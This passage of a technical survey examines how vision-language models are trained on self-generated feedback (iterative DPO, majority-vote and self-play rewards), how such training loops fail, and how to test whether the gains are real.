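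The two findings are compatible. A judge that can solve a university-level question can recognize the right answer to it, and strong models do well on both tests. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs. The linear heads are much closer to one another in ability, and none of them can work through a problem. A high correlation across very different judges is little help in choosing between two similar ones, or in predicting how well a judge will rate captions, which have no single right answer.

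Research on text-only models suggests the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N performance well but is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) finds only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Some reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

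One reason, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) emphasizes, is that benchmark pairs come from other models, whereas in training the judge scores only the current policy's answers. Another reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. Its alternative measure, which weights errors by the harm they do, usually predicts the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, but its predictions are sometimes still poor.

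A benchmark is therefore most useful for rejecting judges. A judge that scores near chance on hallucination pairs is a poor choice for reducing hallucination, and category scores can expose a bias towards length. To choose among the remaining judges, Li, Fan and colleagues advise testing how well each picks the best answer from several generated by the builder's own policy. This takes a few hundred prompts with checkable answers, and the test should include some alternatives that don't require training a judge. On MathVista and MMMU, choosing the most common of 16 answers (majority voting) beat their judge heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On 500 harder questions, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was often confidently wrong, the small head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and majority voting 66.8%. But using the untrained 2-billion-parameter model's probabilities to choose gave 76.0%,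 so most of the advantage over majority voting came without training a judge.

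## Repeating the training over several rounds

The judge's labels cover only answers that the policy produced before training. Training changes the policy's answers, so several of the methods above work in rounds and collect new answers in each one.

### Why pairs go stale

Suppose a model miscounts the oranges in a photograph 40% of the time, and a preference pair ranks the right count above the wrong one. After some training, the model makes this mistake only 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO still gives the pair a weight of about 0.41, compared with 0.5 at the start, so training continues to push down an answer that the model now rarely gives. Lowering the probability of such a rare answer mostly makes the model's likeliest answer even more likely, which is the squeezing effect that Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe. Meanwhile, the model may have started calling the fruit bowl a plate,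 an error that no pair covers.

New answers contain the current model's mistakes, so they should be more useful than answers from earlier rounds. How much more useful is uncertain, because the two studies of repeated DPO below collect new answers in every round and neither reports a control trained for just as long on the first round's pairs.

### What to renew

| Part | Effect of renewing it | Effect of keeping it |
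|---|---|---|
| Answers | Pairs match the current policy, but sampling takes a lot of computing time | No cost, but the pairs go stale |
| Judge | Labels may improve, or the judge may become more lenient | Scores stay comparable, but blind spots remain |
| Prompts | Training covers new material, which someone or something must supply | Cheap, but the model keeps seeing the same images |
| Reference model | The policy can keep moving | Total drift stays limited, and so does improvement |

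Answers and labels tend to be the main expense, as they were for RLAIF-V.

The choice of reference model is less visible but matters over many rounds. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the result of each round becomes the next reference model and the reward $r$ stays the same, then after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid I,x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid I,x)\,e^{T\,r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

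Nine rounds with $\beta=0.1$ therefore allow as much drift as a single round with $\beta\approx 0.011$.

Small biases in the judge build up in the same way. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 51.2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward lead of 0.05. At the training optimum, this lead multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$ in one round and by $e^{4.5}\approx 90$ in nine. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but each round still pushes the model toward longer answers.

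### Nine rounds on video

In *ISR-DPO* (first called i-SRT), Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this drift in a 7-billion-parameter video model. The first round uses an existing preference dataset, so the method needs outside labels to start. In each later round, the model answers each of the same 17,000 video prompts twice, picks the better answer itself and trains on the pair with DPO.

When the model judged from the video alone, the answers it preferred became longer and less tied to what the video showed. After nine rounds, it described a long jump video as showing a sprinter crossing the finish line with "determination and exertion". The answer is fluent and would suit many athletics videos.

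As a remedy, Ahn and colleagues have the model write a description of the video and use it as additional evidence when judging. The model revises the description in every round. On 100 questions, each shown to 15 annotators, the model's judgments agreed with people's 75% of the time with the description and 59% without it. The answers also stayed shorter. For the long-jump clip, the model now mentioned a jump and a landing in the sand pit.

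| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-QA | 75.6% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 68.2% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| SSV2-QA | 48.9% | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.2% | 75.7% | 77.0% |

Average accuracy rose by about 1.4 points per round up to the fifth round and by 0.3 points per round after that. The benchmarks also include a grade for answer quality, which hardly changed. On TGIF-QA, accuracy rose by five points while the average grade went from 3.10 to 3.12.

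Without the descriptions, the average still reached 75.6%, about four fifths of the full gain. Revising the descriptions each round worked better than using the first round's throughout (76.2%) or writing new ones from scratch each time (75.8%). Oddly, most of the gain came from a judge that agrees with people only 59% of the time. A control with random labels, like the one Li, Fan and colleagues ran, would be informative here.

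### Three rounds from unlabelled images

*Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents SENA, which starts from images without questions or labels. Before the first round, LLaVA-1.5-7B writes a question about each of 18,000 images. It then checks whether the image contains the answer and replaces the question if not. In one example, it replaces "What is the name of the person in the image?" with a question about what the man is carrying on his back. Each image also gets a standard request for a description.

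Every round uses 6,000 new images. The current model answers both questions about each image, then improves its answers using its own description. The improved answers become the chosen ones, and the model's answers about a very noisy copy of the image become the rejected ones. The loss is DPO plus a term that makes the improved descriptions more probable. The reference model is a copy of the previous round's model.

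| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 35.1% | 25.2% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| AMBER objects mentioned | 51.8% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 71.7% | 75.1% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 59.6 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| MM-Vet | 31.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 1.90 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| MMBench | 64.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

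The first round brought most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench and about two thirds of the fall in hallucinations on AMBER. In the third round, accuracy on yes/no questions rose by almost four points, but the MMHal-Bench and MMBench scores slipped. The descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects present, so some of the later fall in hallucinations may come from saying less. Tan and colleagues report a plateau after three rounds.

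They also ran one round of a simpler version, without the question check, the improved answers or the extra loss term. This only lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 35.1% to 34.4%, so repeating it would probably not have achieved much.

The loop uses no labels, but its images come from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. The model had already trained on questions and answers about many of these images, as in SeVa.

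### Agreement as the reward

In repeated DPO, the preference pairs still become outdated during a round as the model changes. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by sampling new answers before every update. GRPO, for example, has the model answer each question several times, gives each answer a reward, and compares that reward with the group's average. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer.

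Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, instead treat the most common answer as correct. In their method, MM-UPT, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer:

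$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the rewards for that question and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a geometry question eight times, with 12 in five cases and 15 in three. The rewards are 1 for each 12 and 0 for each 15. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625\times 0.375}\approx 0.484$. The advantages are

$$A_{12}=\frac{1-0.625}{0.484}\approx +0.77,\qquad A_{15}=\frac{0-0.625}{0.484}\approx -1.29$$

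so training makes 12 more probable and 15 less probable.

This calculation does not use the true answer. If the correct length is 15, the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29, and the model becomes more confident in its mistake. A correct answer gets a larger penalty when fewer answers agree with it. With seven answers of 12 and one of 15, the 15 gets −2.65.

Whether this helps depends on how often the majority is right. If a model makes ten independent attempts at a question with two possible answers, and each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, more than half will be right in 85% of cases. If each attempt has only a 30% chance, the figure is 5%. Voting helps less in practice because attempts by the same model are not independent, since a model that misreads a line once will often misread it again.

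Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of visual mathematics questions with the answers hidden. They also had the model write its own questions about the same images. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 49.5% before this training.

| Training set | Known answers | Agreement | Agreement, self-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
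| GeoQA | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| MMR1 | 53.2% | 53.2% | 52.2% |

Rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding known answers on two of the three sets, even though the agreement reward uses no outside information. On the same model, DPO with the model as its own judge scored between 50.3% and 51.2%. STIC lowered the average slightly, though its pairs of descriptions were not designed to teach mathematics.

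The method failed on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions that the model rarely answers correctly. Training on it lowered the model's average score from 49.5% to 44.1%, with losses on all four benchmarks. Wei and colleagues recommend training a model on labelled data first and using agreement only to refine it.

### Models that write their own questions

When a model writes its own questions, it can adjust their difficulty as it improves. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, train two copies of a model in turn. A questioner writes questions about unlabelled images, and a reasoner learns to answer them with agreement as the reward. If a share $c$ of the reasoner's answers matches the most common one, the questioner's reward is

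$$r=1-|2c-1|$$

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions about the same image. A unanimous answer earns nothing, an even split earns 1, and five matching answers out of eight earn 0.75. The reasoner trains only on questions where $c$ is between 0.25 and 0.75.

This design favours questions on which the majority vote is least reliable. He and colleagues checked the labels on questions about 200 images in each round and estimated that 72% were right in the first, 65% in the second and 61% in the third. Even so, the reasoner's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 39.0% to 49.0% over the three rounds.

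The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Some of the published averages don't match the individual scores, so the averages below are recalculated from the seven scores. The control is a reasoner trained on questions from an untrained questioner.

| Base model | Before | Control | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2% | 39.4% | 45.6% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
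| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4% | 46.1% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 49.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4% | 45.8% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 51.3% |

The smallest model improved greatly, but its starting scores look too low. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions where guessing should give about 50%, it rose from 32.8% to 91.8% after one round. It probably learned to give answers in the expected form as well as to interpret images better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was behind the control for two rounds and ahead only in the third, and MiMo ended slightly below where it began.

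He and colleagues also compared VisPlay with GRPO on human-labelled questions and found the overall results competitive, but this finding depends on including HallusionBench. On the other six benchmarks, training with human labels was better by about 2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 points for the larger one.

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoLMM* that an all-or-nothing reward is too harsh for images, where early answers vary a lot. They give each answer a reward of $p^{0.7}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that match it, with a deduction for long responses. In the geometry example, each 12 would get 0.72 and each 15 would get 0.50, a smaller gap than under an all-or-nothing reward. The questioner earns most when the answers disagree moderately.

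After training on 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometry, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by an average of 1.3 points across eight benchmarks. Its ChartQA score rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. The 72-billion-parameter version improved by 1.5 points, which makes it unlikely that only weak models benefit. With a majority-vote reward, the smaller model's average fell by 0.4 points.

That last result seems to contradict MM-UPT, which gained up to 3.7 points from majority votes. But MM-UPT used GRPO on questions that suited the model, whereas Thawakar and colleagues used a simpler algorithm and updated the model after each question. The difference in results may be due more to the training than to the reward.

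Two successors to *EvoLMM* change different parts of the loop. *iReasoner* (2026) also rewards agreement between the reasoning steps of answers that reached the most common result. This could help expose right answers reached by bad reasoning, though samples can also share a faulty step. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no existing images. One copy of the model proposes a scene, another writes code that draws it, and a third answers questions about the resulting image.

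### Playing against itself

A game can provide a reward that doesn't depend on agreement. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has copies of a model play "Who Is the Spy?" Four players see an image and the fifth, the spy, sees a blank one. All five give clues about the image in turn, and the spy has to bluff using what the others say. The four then vote on who the spy is. The program assigned the roles, so it can check whether each vote is right.

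A correct vote earns a reward of 1, a wrong vote earns −1, and a vote of "n/a" earns −0.5. The clues have a separate, zero-sum reward. If all four other players identify the spy, the spy gets −0.4 and each of the others gets +0.1.

Training on clues alone stopped helping early, because players who vote badly can't tell good clues from poor ones. Wang and colleagues therefore alternate between training the model to give clues and training it to vote. Once about 90% of votes are right, they switch to clues, which makes the spy harder to find. When errors reach 40%, or "n/a" votes become common, they switch back to voting. On LogicVista, a test of visual reasoning, alternating scored 2 points higher than training on clues alone and 1 point higher than training on votes alone.

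With computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on six reasoning benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.3%. InternVL3-8B rose from 34.7% to 36.5%, and InternVL3-14B from 45.8% to 47.4%. In the same setup, the two InternVL3 models scored 35.2% and 45.4% with GRPO on a labelled mathematics dataset.

Some versions of the game need more outside help than others. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes one in which the spy sees a slightly edited image instead of a blank one. According to Thawakar and colleagues, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini helped produce those edited images.

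### What happened on newer models

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* retested these methods on Qwen3-VL. The table gives the change in average accuracy over ten benchmarks, in points.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
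| Program-computed answers | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

The earlier methods gained far less here than in their own papers. The last row is the paper's own method, so the researchers had less reason to get the best results from the others. But Thawakar and colleagues also found almost no gain from *Vision-Zero* on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.1 points over eight benchmarks). They measured no improvement on MathVista, where Wang and colleagues reported a gain of four points. The two groups used different evaluation software, which may explain part of the difference.

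Qwen3-VL's longer training probably left less to gain from agreement, but the models could still improve, since program-computed answers helped at every size. The most likely reason for the difference is that a program can reward a correct answer even when most of the model's samples are wrong, while agreement can only select among answers the model already favours.

### How loops fail

The most direct failure is that a model confirms its own errors. In MM-UPT's training on MMR1, agreement rose steadily and the answers became less varied, while benchmark accuracy improved. Agreement and variety would change in the same way if the model were settling on wrong answers. Checking the accuracy of a small sample of labels in each round reveals the problem early. At around 70% accuracy, checking 200 labels gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, just enough to notice a fall like VisPlay's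 from 72% to 61%.

Text-only models have shown similar problems. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* cites R-Zero, a questioner and solver whose label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. It also cites work by Shafayat and colleagues in which training on majority votes eventually favoured confident wrong answers and collapsed.

Repeated rounds of training can also make answers and questions less varied. If all eight answers to a question agree, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Questions can also become repetitive, which Thawakar and colleagues sometimes saw when they trained all the model's parameters. Training only small added matrices (LoRA) avoided this and gave better results. Developers can track the share of questions with unanimous answers and the share of near-duplicate questions. Some loss of variety is normal as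 a model learns, so it is a warning sign mainly when accuracy has stopped rising.

Rewarding the questioner only for agreement would encourage easy questions. To detect this, a builder can keep a frozen copy of the original model and test it on each round's questions. In *VisPlay*, the original model's accuracy fell from 39.0% on the first round's questions to 37.5% and then 36.0%, so the questions were getting slightly harder. The builder can also check whether the model can answer the questions without the image. The method with program-computed answers drops any question that the model gets right in at least three of four such attempts.

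However, harder questions are not always better. Answers can split evenly because a question is difficult or because it is ambiguous, and VisPlay's questioner gets the same reward either way. The frozen copy would do badly on both kinds, so this test needs to be used together with the label check.

Finally, the first model may be too weak to start the loop. Deng and colleagues list skills that a loop can't easily add later, including basic recognition of what is in an image, reading text in photographs and, for video, following events over time. They write that the loop stalls or collapses without these skills. A builder can test for this before training by comparing the accuracy of the model's most common answer with that of its single answers on a few hundred labelled examples of the planned questions. If voting lowers accuracy, training on votes will probably do the same, as it did on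 ThinkLite-11K. Even if only 40% of the model's answers to a question are correct, the most common answer is still the right one when the rest are scattered over many different errors.

### When to stop

Gains usually shrink quickly. SENA plateaued after three rounds, and CSR's improvement was also small by then. The program-computed answers raised the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score by 3.18 points in the first round but only another 0.66 over the next two combined, even with new questions each round.

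A single bad round is not a good reason to stop, since *ISR-DPO* did worse on one benchmark in its seventh round and then recovered. A small gain on one benchmark is also not a good reason to continue, because it may be within the margin of error. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 75%, that margin is about 2.7 points either way, so detecting a late-round gain of 0.3 points would take many more questions.

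A reasonable rule is to keep some labelled questions out of training, save the model after every round, stop once two rounds in a row bring no clear improvement on those questions, and use the saved model that did best on them. A poor result on the label checks can be a reason to stop sooner, since accuracy sometimes keeps rising after the labels have begun to get worse, as it did in *VisPlay*.

Further rounds may stop being worth the resources they use before any of these signs appear. In *ISR-DPO*, the last four rounds used as many prompts as the previous four but brought less than a quarter of the gain.

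## Testing whether self-generated feedback worked

Saving the best model from several rounds determines when to stop training, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused the improvement. A model can also score higher because it trained for longer, learned the expected answer format or began to describe less. Ruling out these explanations requires training the same model in other ways and comparing the results.

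### Five comparisons

| Compare the trained model with | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| The untouched model, with the same prompts and length limit | A gain that comes from an easier test |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning with the same compute | A gain from extra training or from learning the answer format |
| The same model after DPO on randomly labelled pairs | A gain that DPO brings whatever the labels |
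| The same model trained on equally many human-labelled pairs | A win over human data that comes only from having more pairs |
| The same model trained on pairs from a stronger model | A ceiling set by the model's own weak judgement, if the two results match |

Before any further training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR-S score of 48.8 in the CSR paper, 50.8 in the SIMA paper and 66.8 in the POVID paper. That 18-point spread is larger than many of the gains papers report, so a starting score copied from another paper is of little use for measuring improvement.

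Yang and colleagues made the second comparison. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on corrected and preferred answers, without any rejected ones, and the share of its Object HalBench answers that mentioned an invented object fell from 55.7% to 28.0%. Adding DPO lowered it to 13.0%. Imitating good answers therefore accounted for almost two thirds of the total fall. If they had reported only the first and last figures, all of it would have appeared to come from preference training.

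A comparison that matches compute should count the compute used to generate and label the preference pairs. For the smaller RLAIF-V model, generating and labelling them took eight times as long as training.

Randomly labeled pairs are the easiest control to run because they need no judge. In the one test described above, by Li, Fan and colleagues, random labels reduced hallucination about as much as verified ones.

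### When self-generated data beat human data

Zhou and colleagues argue that CSR captures a model's own preferences better than data from people or other models can. These are some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Training data | CHAIR-S | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 63.4 | 30.5 |
| Human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF | 38.7 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Human corrections from RLHF-V | 29.7 | 65.4 | 30.9 |
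| CSR, one round | 26.6 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| CSR, three rounds | 21.0 | 71.1 | 33.9 |

The model trained on human comparisons had one round of DPO, while CSR's main result comes from three rounds, each with new answers. After one round, CSR was 12.1 points ahead of that model on CHAIR-S. The other two rounds added 5.6 points, so extra training explains about a third of the final gap. CSR's one-round lead over the model trained on human corrections is only 3.1 points, or about 15 of 500 captions, which could easily be chance.

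The rest of the gap doesn't show that the model judges better than people do, because the people had compared or corrected answers from other models, whereas CSR's pairs contain LLaVA-1.5's own answers. CSR also used CLIP to help choose the best and worst results of a wide search.

The RLAIF-V experiment by Yu and colleagues on the RLHF-V prompts comes closer to separating these effects. Training on the original human-corrected pairs, whose rejected answers came from other models, gave an Object HalBench rate of 28.5%. Using the model's own answers as the rejected ones lowered the rate by 2.8 points, to 25.7%. Using them as the chosen ones too lowered it by another 15.6 points, to 10.1%.

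A later experiment had a similar result. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, sampled five answers per prompt from LLaVA-1.5. They used a trained classifier to pick one without hallucinations as the chosen answer and one with hallucinations as the rejected answer. They then replaced only the chosen answers with the datasets' correct answers. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.7% with the model's own chosen answers and 24.3% with the datasets' answers. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 34% and 48%.

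The comparison is less convincing because both versions followed a first round that had already used supplied answers as the chosen ones. The second version therefore got more of the same kind of data, while the first got a new kind.

Both experiments support using on-policy answers, but neither compares human judgement with the model's own. In the first, a larger model provided the labels. In the second, they came from a classifier that was given the correct answer and had been trained on 8,400 answers labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3.

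Yu and colleagues also looked into why the RLHF-V corrections helped LLaVA-1.5 so little. Muffin wrote 39% of the original answers in the released dataset, and the first LLaVA wrote 29%. Across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5's scores barely correlate with Muffin's (−0.09) or the first LLaVA's (−0.08), but correlate strongly with OmniLMM's (0.81). This would explain why pairs made for OmniLMM did help LLaVA-1.5. However, each correlation is based on only eight scores per model, and each score is based on only 12 questions.

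Research on text-only models suggests a cleaner design. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabels an existing dataset with a single preference model, which keeps differences in labelling separate from differences between the answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), also on text-only models, finds that on-policy data works best for mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, while answers from other models help more with creative writing and personal recommendations. Hallucination is closer to mathematics and coding in this respect, so the results above may not carry over to tone or usefulness.

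### Equal numbers on one model

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough controlled study, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, with DPO on three public datasets, each cut to 5,000 random pairs. They tried several training settings for each dataset and reported the best result. In the MMHal-Bench column, GPT-4o graded the answers and could also see the image.

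| Training data (about 5,000 pairs) | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | POPE | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 86.4 | 68.1% |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 84.4 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4V's ratings (VLFeedback) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 86.3 | 68.0% |
| GPT-4V's inserted errors (POVID) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 88.2 | 71.8% |
| The model's own errors (BDHS) | 2.99 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 74.1% |

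The human corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench score and the worst result on everything else. The ranking also changed with the number of pairs. With the full datasets, POVID scored slightly higher than VLFeedback on MMHal-Bench (3.07 against 2.99), but with 5,000 pairs each it scored slightly lower.

BDHS is the researchers' own method and uses the same images, prompts and chosen answers as POVID. To get a rejected answer, they hide about 99% of the image tokens from the model, give it the start of each sentence in the chosen answer and let it finish the sentence. If the result is too similar to the chosen answer, the model tries again. On most measures, these rejected answers worked at least as well as GPT-4V's. The chosen answers still came from LLaVA's instruction data, so only the rejected answer in each pair was self-generated.

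In another test, Amirloo and colleagues varied which model wrote the chosen answers, and made the rejected answers by having GPT-4 add errors to the chosen ones. Training on chosen answers from GPT-4V led to scores of 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench. Using answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, led to 3.01 and 88.6. The chosen answers apparently did not need to come from a strong model, but GPT-4V's judgement still mattered because the researchers used only answers that it had ranked first among several.

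They also isolated the source of the label. LLaVA-1.6-7B produced new answers during training, and either the 7-billion-parameter model or its 34-billion-parameter sibling judged them:

| Judge | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.72 | 81.6 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 |

With the smaller model as judge, hallucination did not improve and the MM-Vet score fell. Yet this judge had picked the right answer in 79% to 93% of held-out pairs from the three public datasets. Those pairs are probably easier to judge than two samples from one model, because they often contain planted errors or answers from different models. Both judges graded whole answers. Checking each claim separately, as RLAIF-V does, might have narrowed the gap between them.

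Finally, they compared human data with the model's own answers on the RLHF-V prompts, with the larger model as judge. The MMHal-Bench scores were nearly equal, at 3.26 for the human corrections and 3.27 for the model's own answers. On LLaVA-Bench, the human corrections scored 70.6 and the model's own answers 79.7, about the same as the untouched model. The model's own answers did not reduce hallucination any further, but they avoided the damage to other skills, which is quite different from the advantage Yu and colleagues found.

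### One method, five results

POVID, which adds errors to correct answers, has had very different results in different papers. All of these are for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Reported in | Test | Before | After POVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The POVID paper | CHAIR-S | 66.8 | 31.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues (CSR) | CHAIR-S | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| Yu and colleagues (RLAIF-V) | Object HalBench | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Object HalBench | 55.7% | 50.7% |
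| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Object HalBench | 55.0% | 36.7% |

The two papers also rank the methods differently. The POVID paper reports a score of 31.8 for POVID and 44.6 for training on the RLHF-V corrections, where lower is better. The CSR paper puts the corrections ahead, at 29.7 to POVID's 35.2.

Chance can explain some of the difference between these results. If the captions are treated as independent samples, the 13.6-point fall in the CSR paper, measured on 500 captions, has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The 6.4-point fall in the RLAIF-V paper, measured on the 300 captions of Object HalBench, has a margin of about 8 points. These two results are therefore compatible with the same true effect, but the 35-point fall in the POVID paper is not compatible with either.

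The tests differ in method as well as size. Object HalBench varies its prompts and uses a language model to find the objects in an answer. Even results on this benchmark aren't always comparable. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5, Yu and colleagues report that 27.8% of object mentions are false, while Yang and colleagues report 16.0%, although they report almost the same share of answers containing a false mention.

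In the last row of the table, from Yu, Xu and colleagues, the share of answers with an error falls by a third, but the share of false mentions falls only from 16.0% to 15.4%. Both can be true only if the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer answers or the answers changed a lot in length.

The training may also have differed. Amirloo and colleagues note that POVID's public code averages two DPO losses, one for each kind of rejected answer, while the paper describes a single loss that combines the rejected answers. When they added the noisy-image step to LLaVA-1.6, its MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.93 to 2.64. They suspect that predicting the rejected answer one token at a time produced nonsense, such as a name with only half of its words changed.

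POVID's effect may also depend on the kind of question. In the RLAIF-V paper, POVID raised accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 73.5% to 82.9%, more than RLAIF-V did, but it hardly improved the model's descriptions.

### What 146 answers can show

The human evaluation of RLAIF-V covers 146 answers. The self-trained OmniLMM hallucinated in 35.6% of them (52 answers), compared with 52.7% (77) before training and 45.9% (67) for GPT-4V. With a true rate of $p$ and $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is about

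$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.356\times 0.644}{146}}\approx 0.078$$

or 8 points either way. A difference between two models has a larger margin, because both rates are uncertain:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}\approx 0.112$$

The gain over the starting point is 17.1 points, well above this margin of 11.2. The lead over GPT-4V is 10.3 points, just below the margin, so the evaluation doesn't quite establish that the trained model hallucinates less than GPT-4V.

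This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but the models answered the same prompts. A paired test counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models hallucinated. If there are $D$ such prompts, a lead of $d$ answers is significant when $d$ is greater than about $1.96\sqrt{D}$. The lead over GPT-4V is 15 answers, which is significant only if $D$ is below 59. If the two models' errors were unrelated, $D$ would be about 71 at these hallucination rates. The results for each prompt would give the actual value of $D$. The gain over the starting point is 25 answers, which is significant however the errors overlap.

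With best-of-16 selection, the rate falls to 29.5%, and the lead over GPT-4V becomes clear even without a paired test. Estimating a single rate with a margin of error of 4 points would take about 550 answers. None of these margins includes variation between training runs or annotators.

### Scores that mislead

A model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less, so even a large test should also measure coverage. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 13.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained by Yu, Xu and colleagues, but the share of objects it mentioned also fell, from 51.6% to 48.6%. In the study by Amirloo and colleagues, training with the human corrections lowered recall while training with the model's own errors raised it, a difference that a test counting only false objects would have missed.

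A tool that helped choose the training pairs is also a poor measure of the outcome. Zhou and colleagues show that CLIP's image-match scores rise over CSR's rounds and take this as a sign that the answers follow the image more closely. But CSR selects answers by that same score, so it would also rise if the model had only learned to write answers that CLIP scores too highly. The lower CHAIR scores are better evidence because CHAIR checks answers against COCO's object labels, which CSR's reward doesn't use.

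Higher benchmark scores can be hard to interpret when related models provide both the labels and the grades. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, and GPT-4 grades LLaVA-Bench. After training on the full dataset, LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 90.6 on LLaVA-Bench, higher than the 34-billion-parameter version without this training, which scored 88.4. The 7B model's POPE accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.8%. Its answers may have become more helpful, but they may also have become more like the answers GPT-4 tends to rate highly.

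GPT-4 makes mistakes as a grader too. On MMHal-Bench, it is given a reference answer and a list of objects but not the image, so it can mark a true detail as invented. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with it on 21 of 96 questions when they compared two models, and people in a check by Yu and colleagues disagreed with 15 of 100 verdicts. The choice of grader can reverse a result. BDHS lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.95 to 2.80 when GPT-4 graded the answers, but raised it from 2.75 to 2.99 when the grader was GPT-4o, which was also given the images.

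Amirloo and colleagues fixed the problem by showing the grader the image. Yu and colleagues thought GPT-4V misread images too often for that, so they gave GPT-4 a human-checked description of about 700 words instead. People agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts. Either method can work, but a new grader needs to be checked against human judgments, especially if it favours the method of the researchers who introduced it.

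Repeating an evaluation can show how noisy it is. Amirloo and colleagues report LLaVA-Bench scores of 80.9 and 79.0 for the same unmodified LLaVA-1.6-7B in two different tables, so a two-point gain on this benchmark is weak evidence of improvement.

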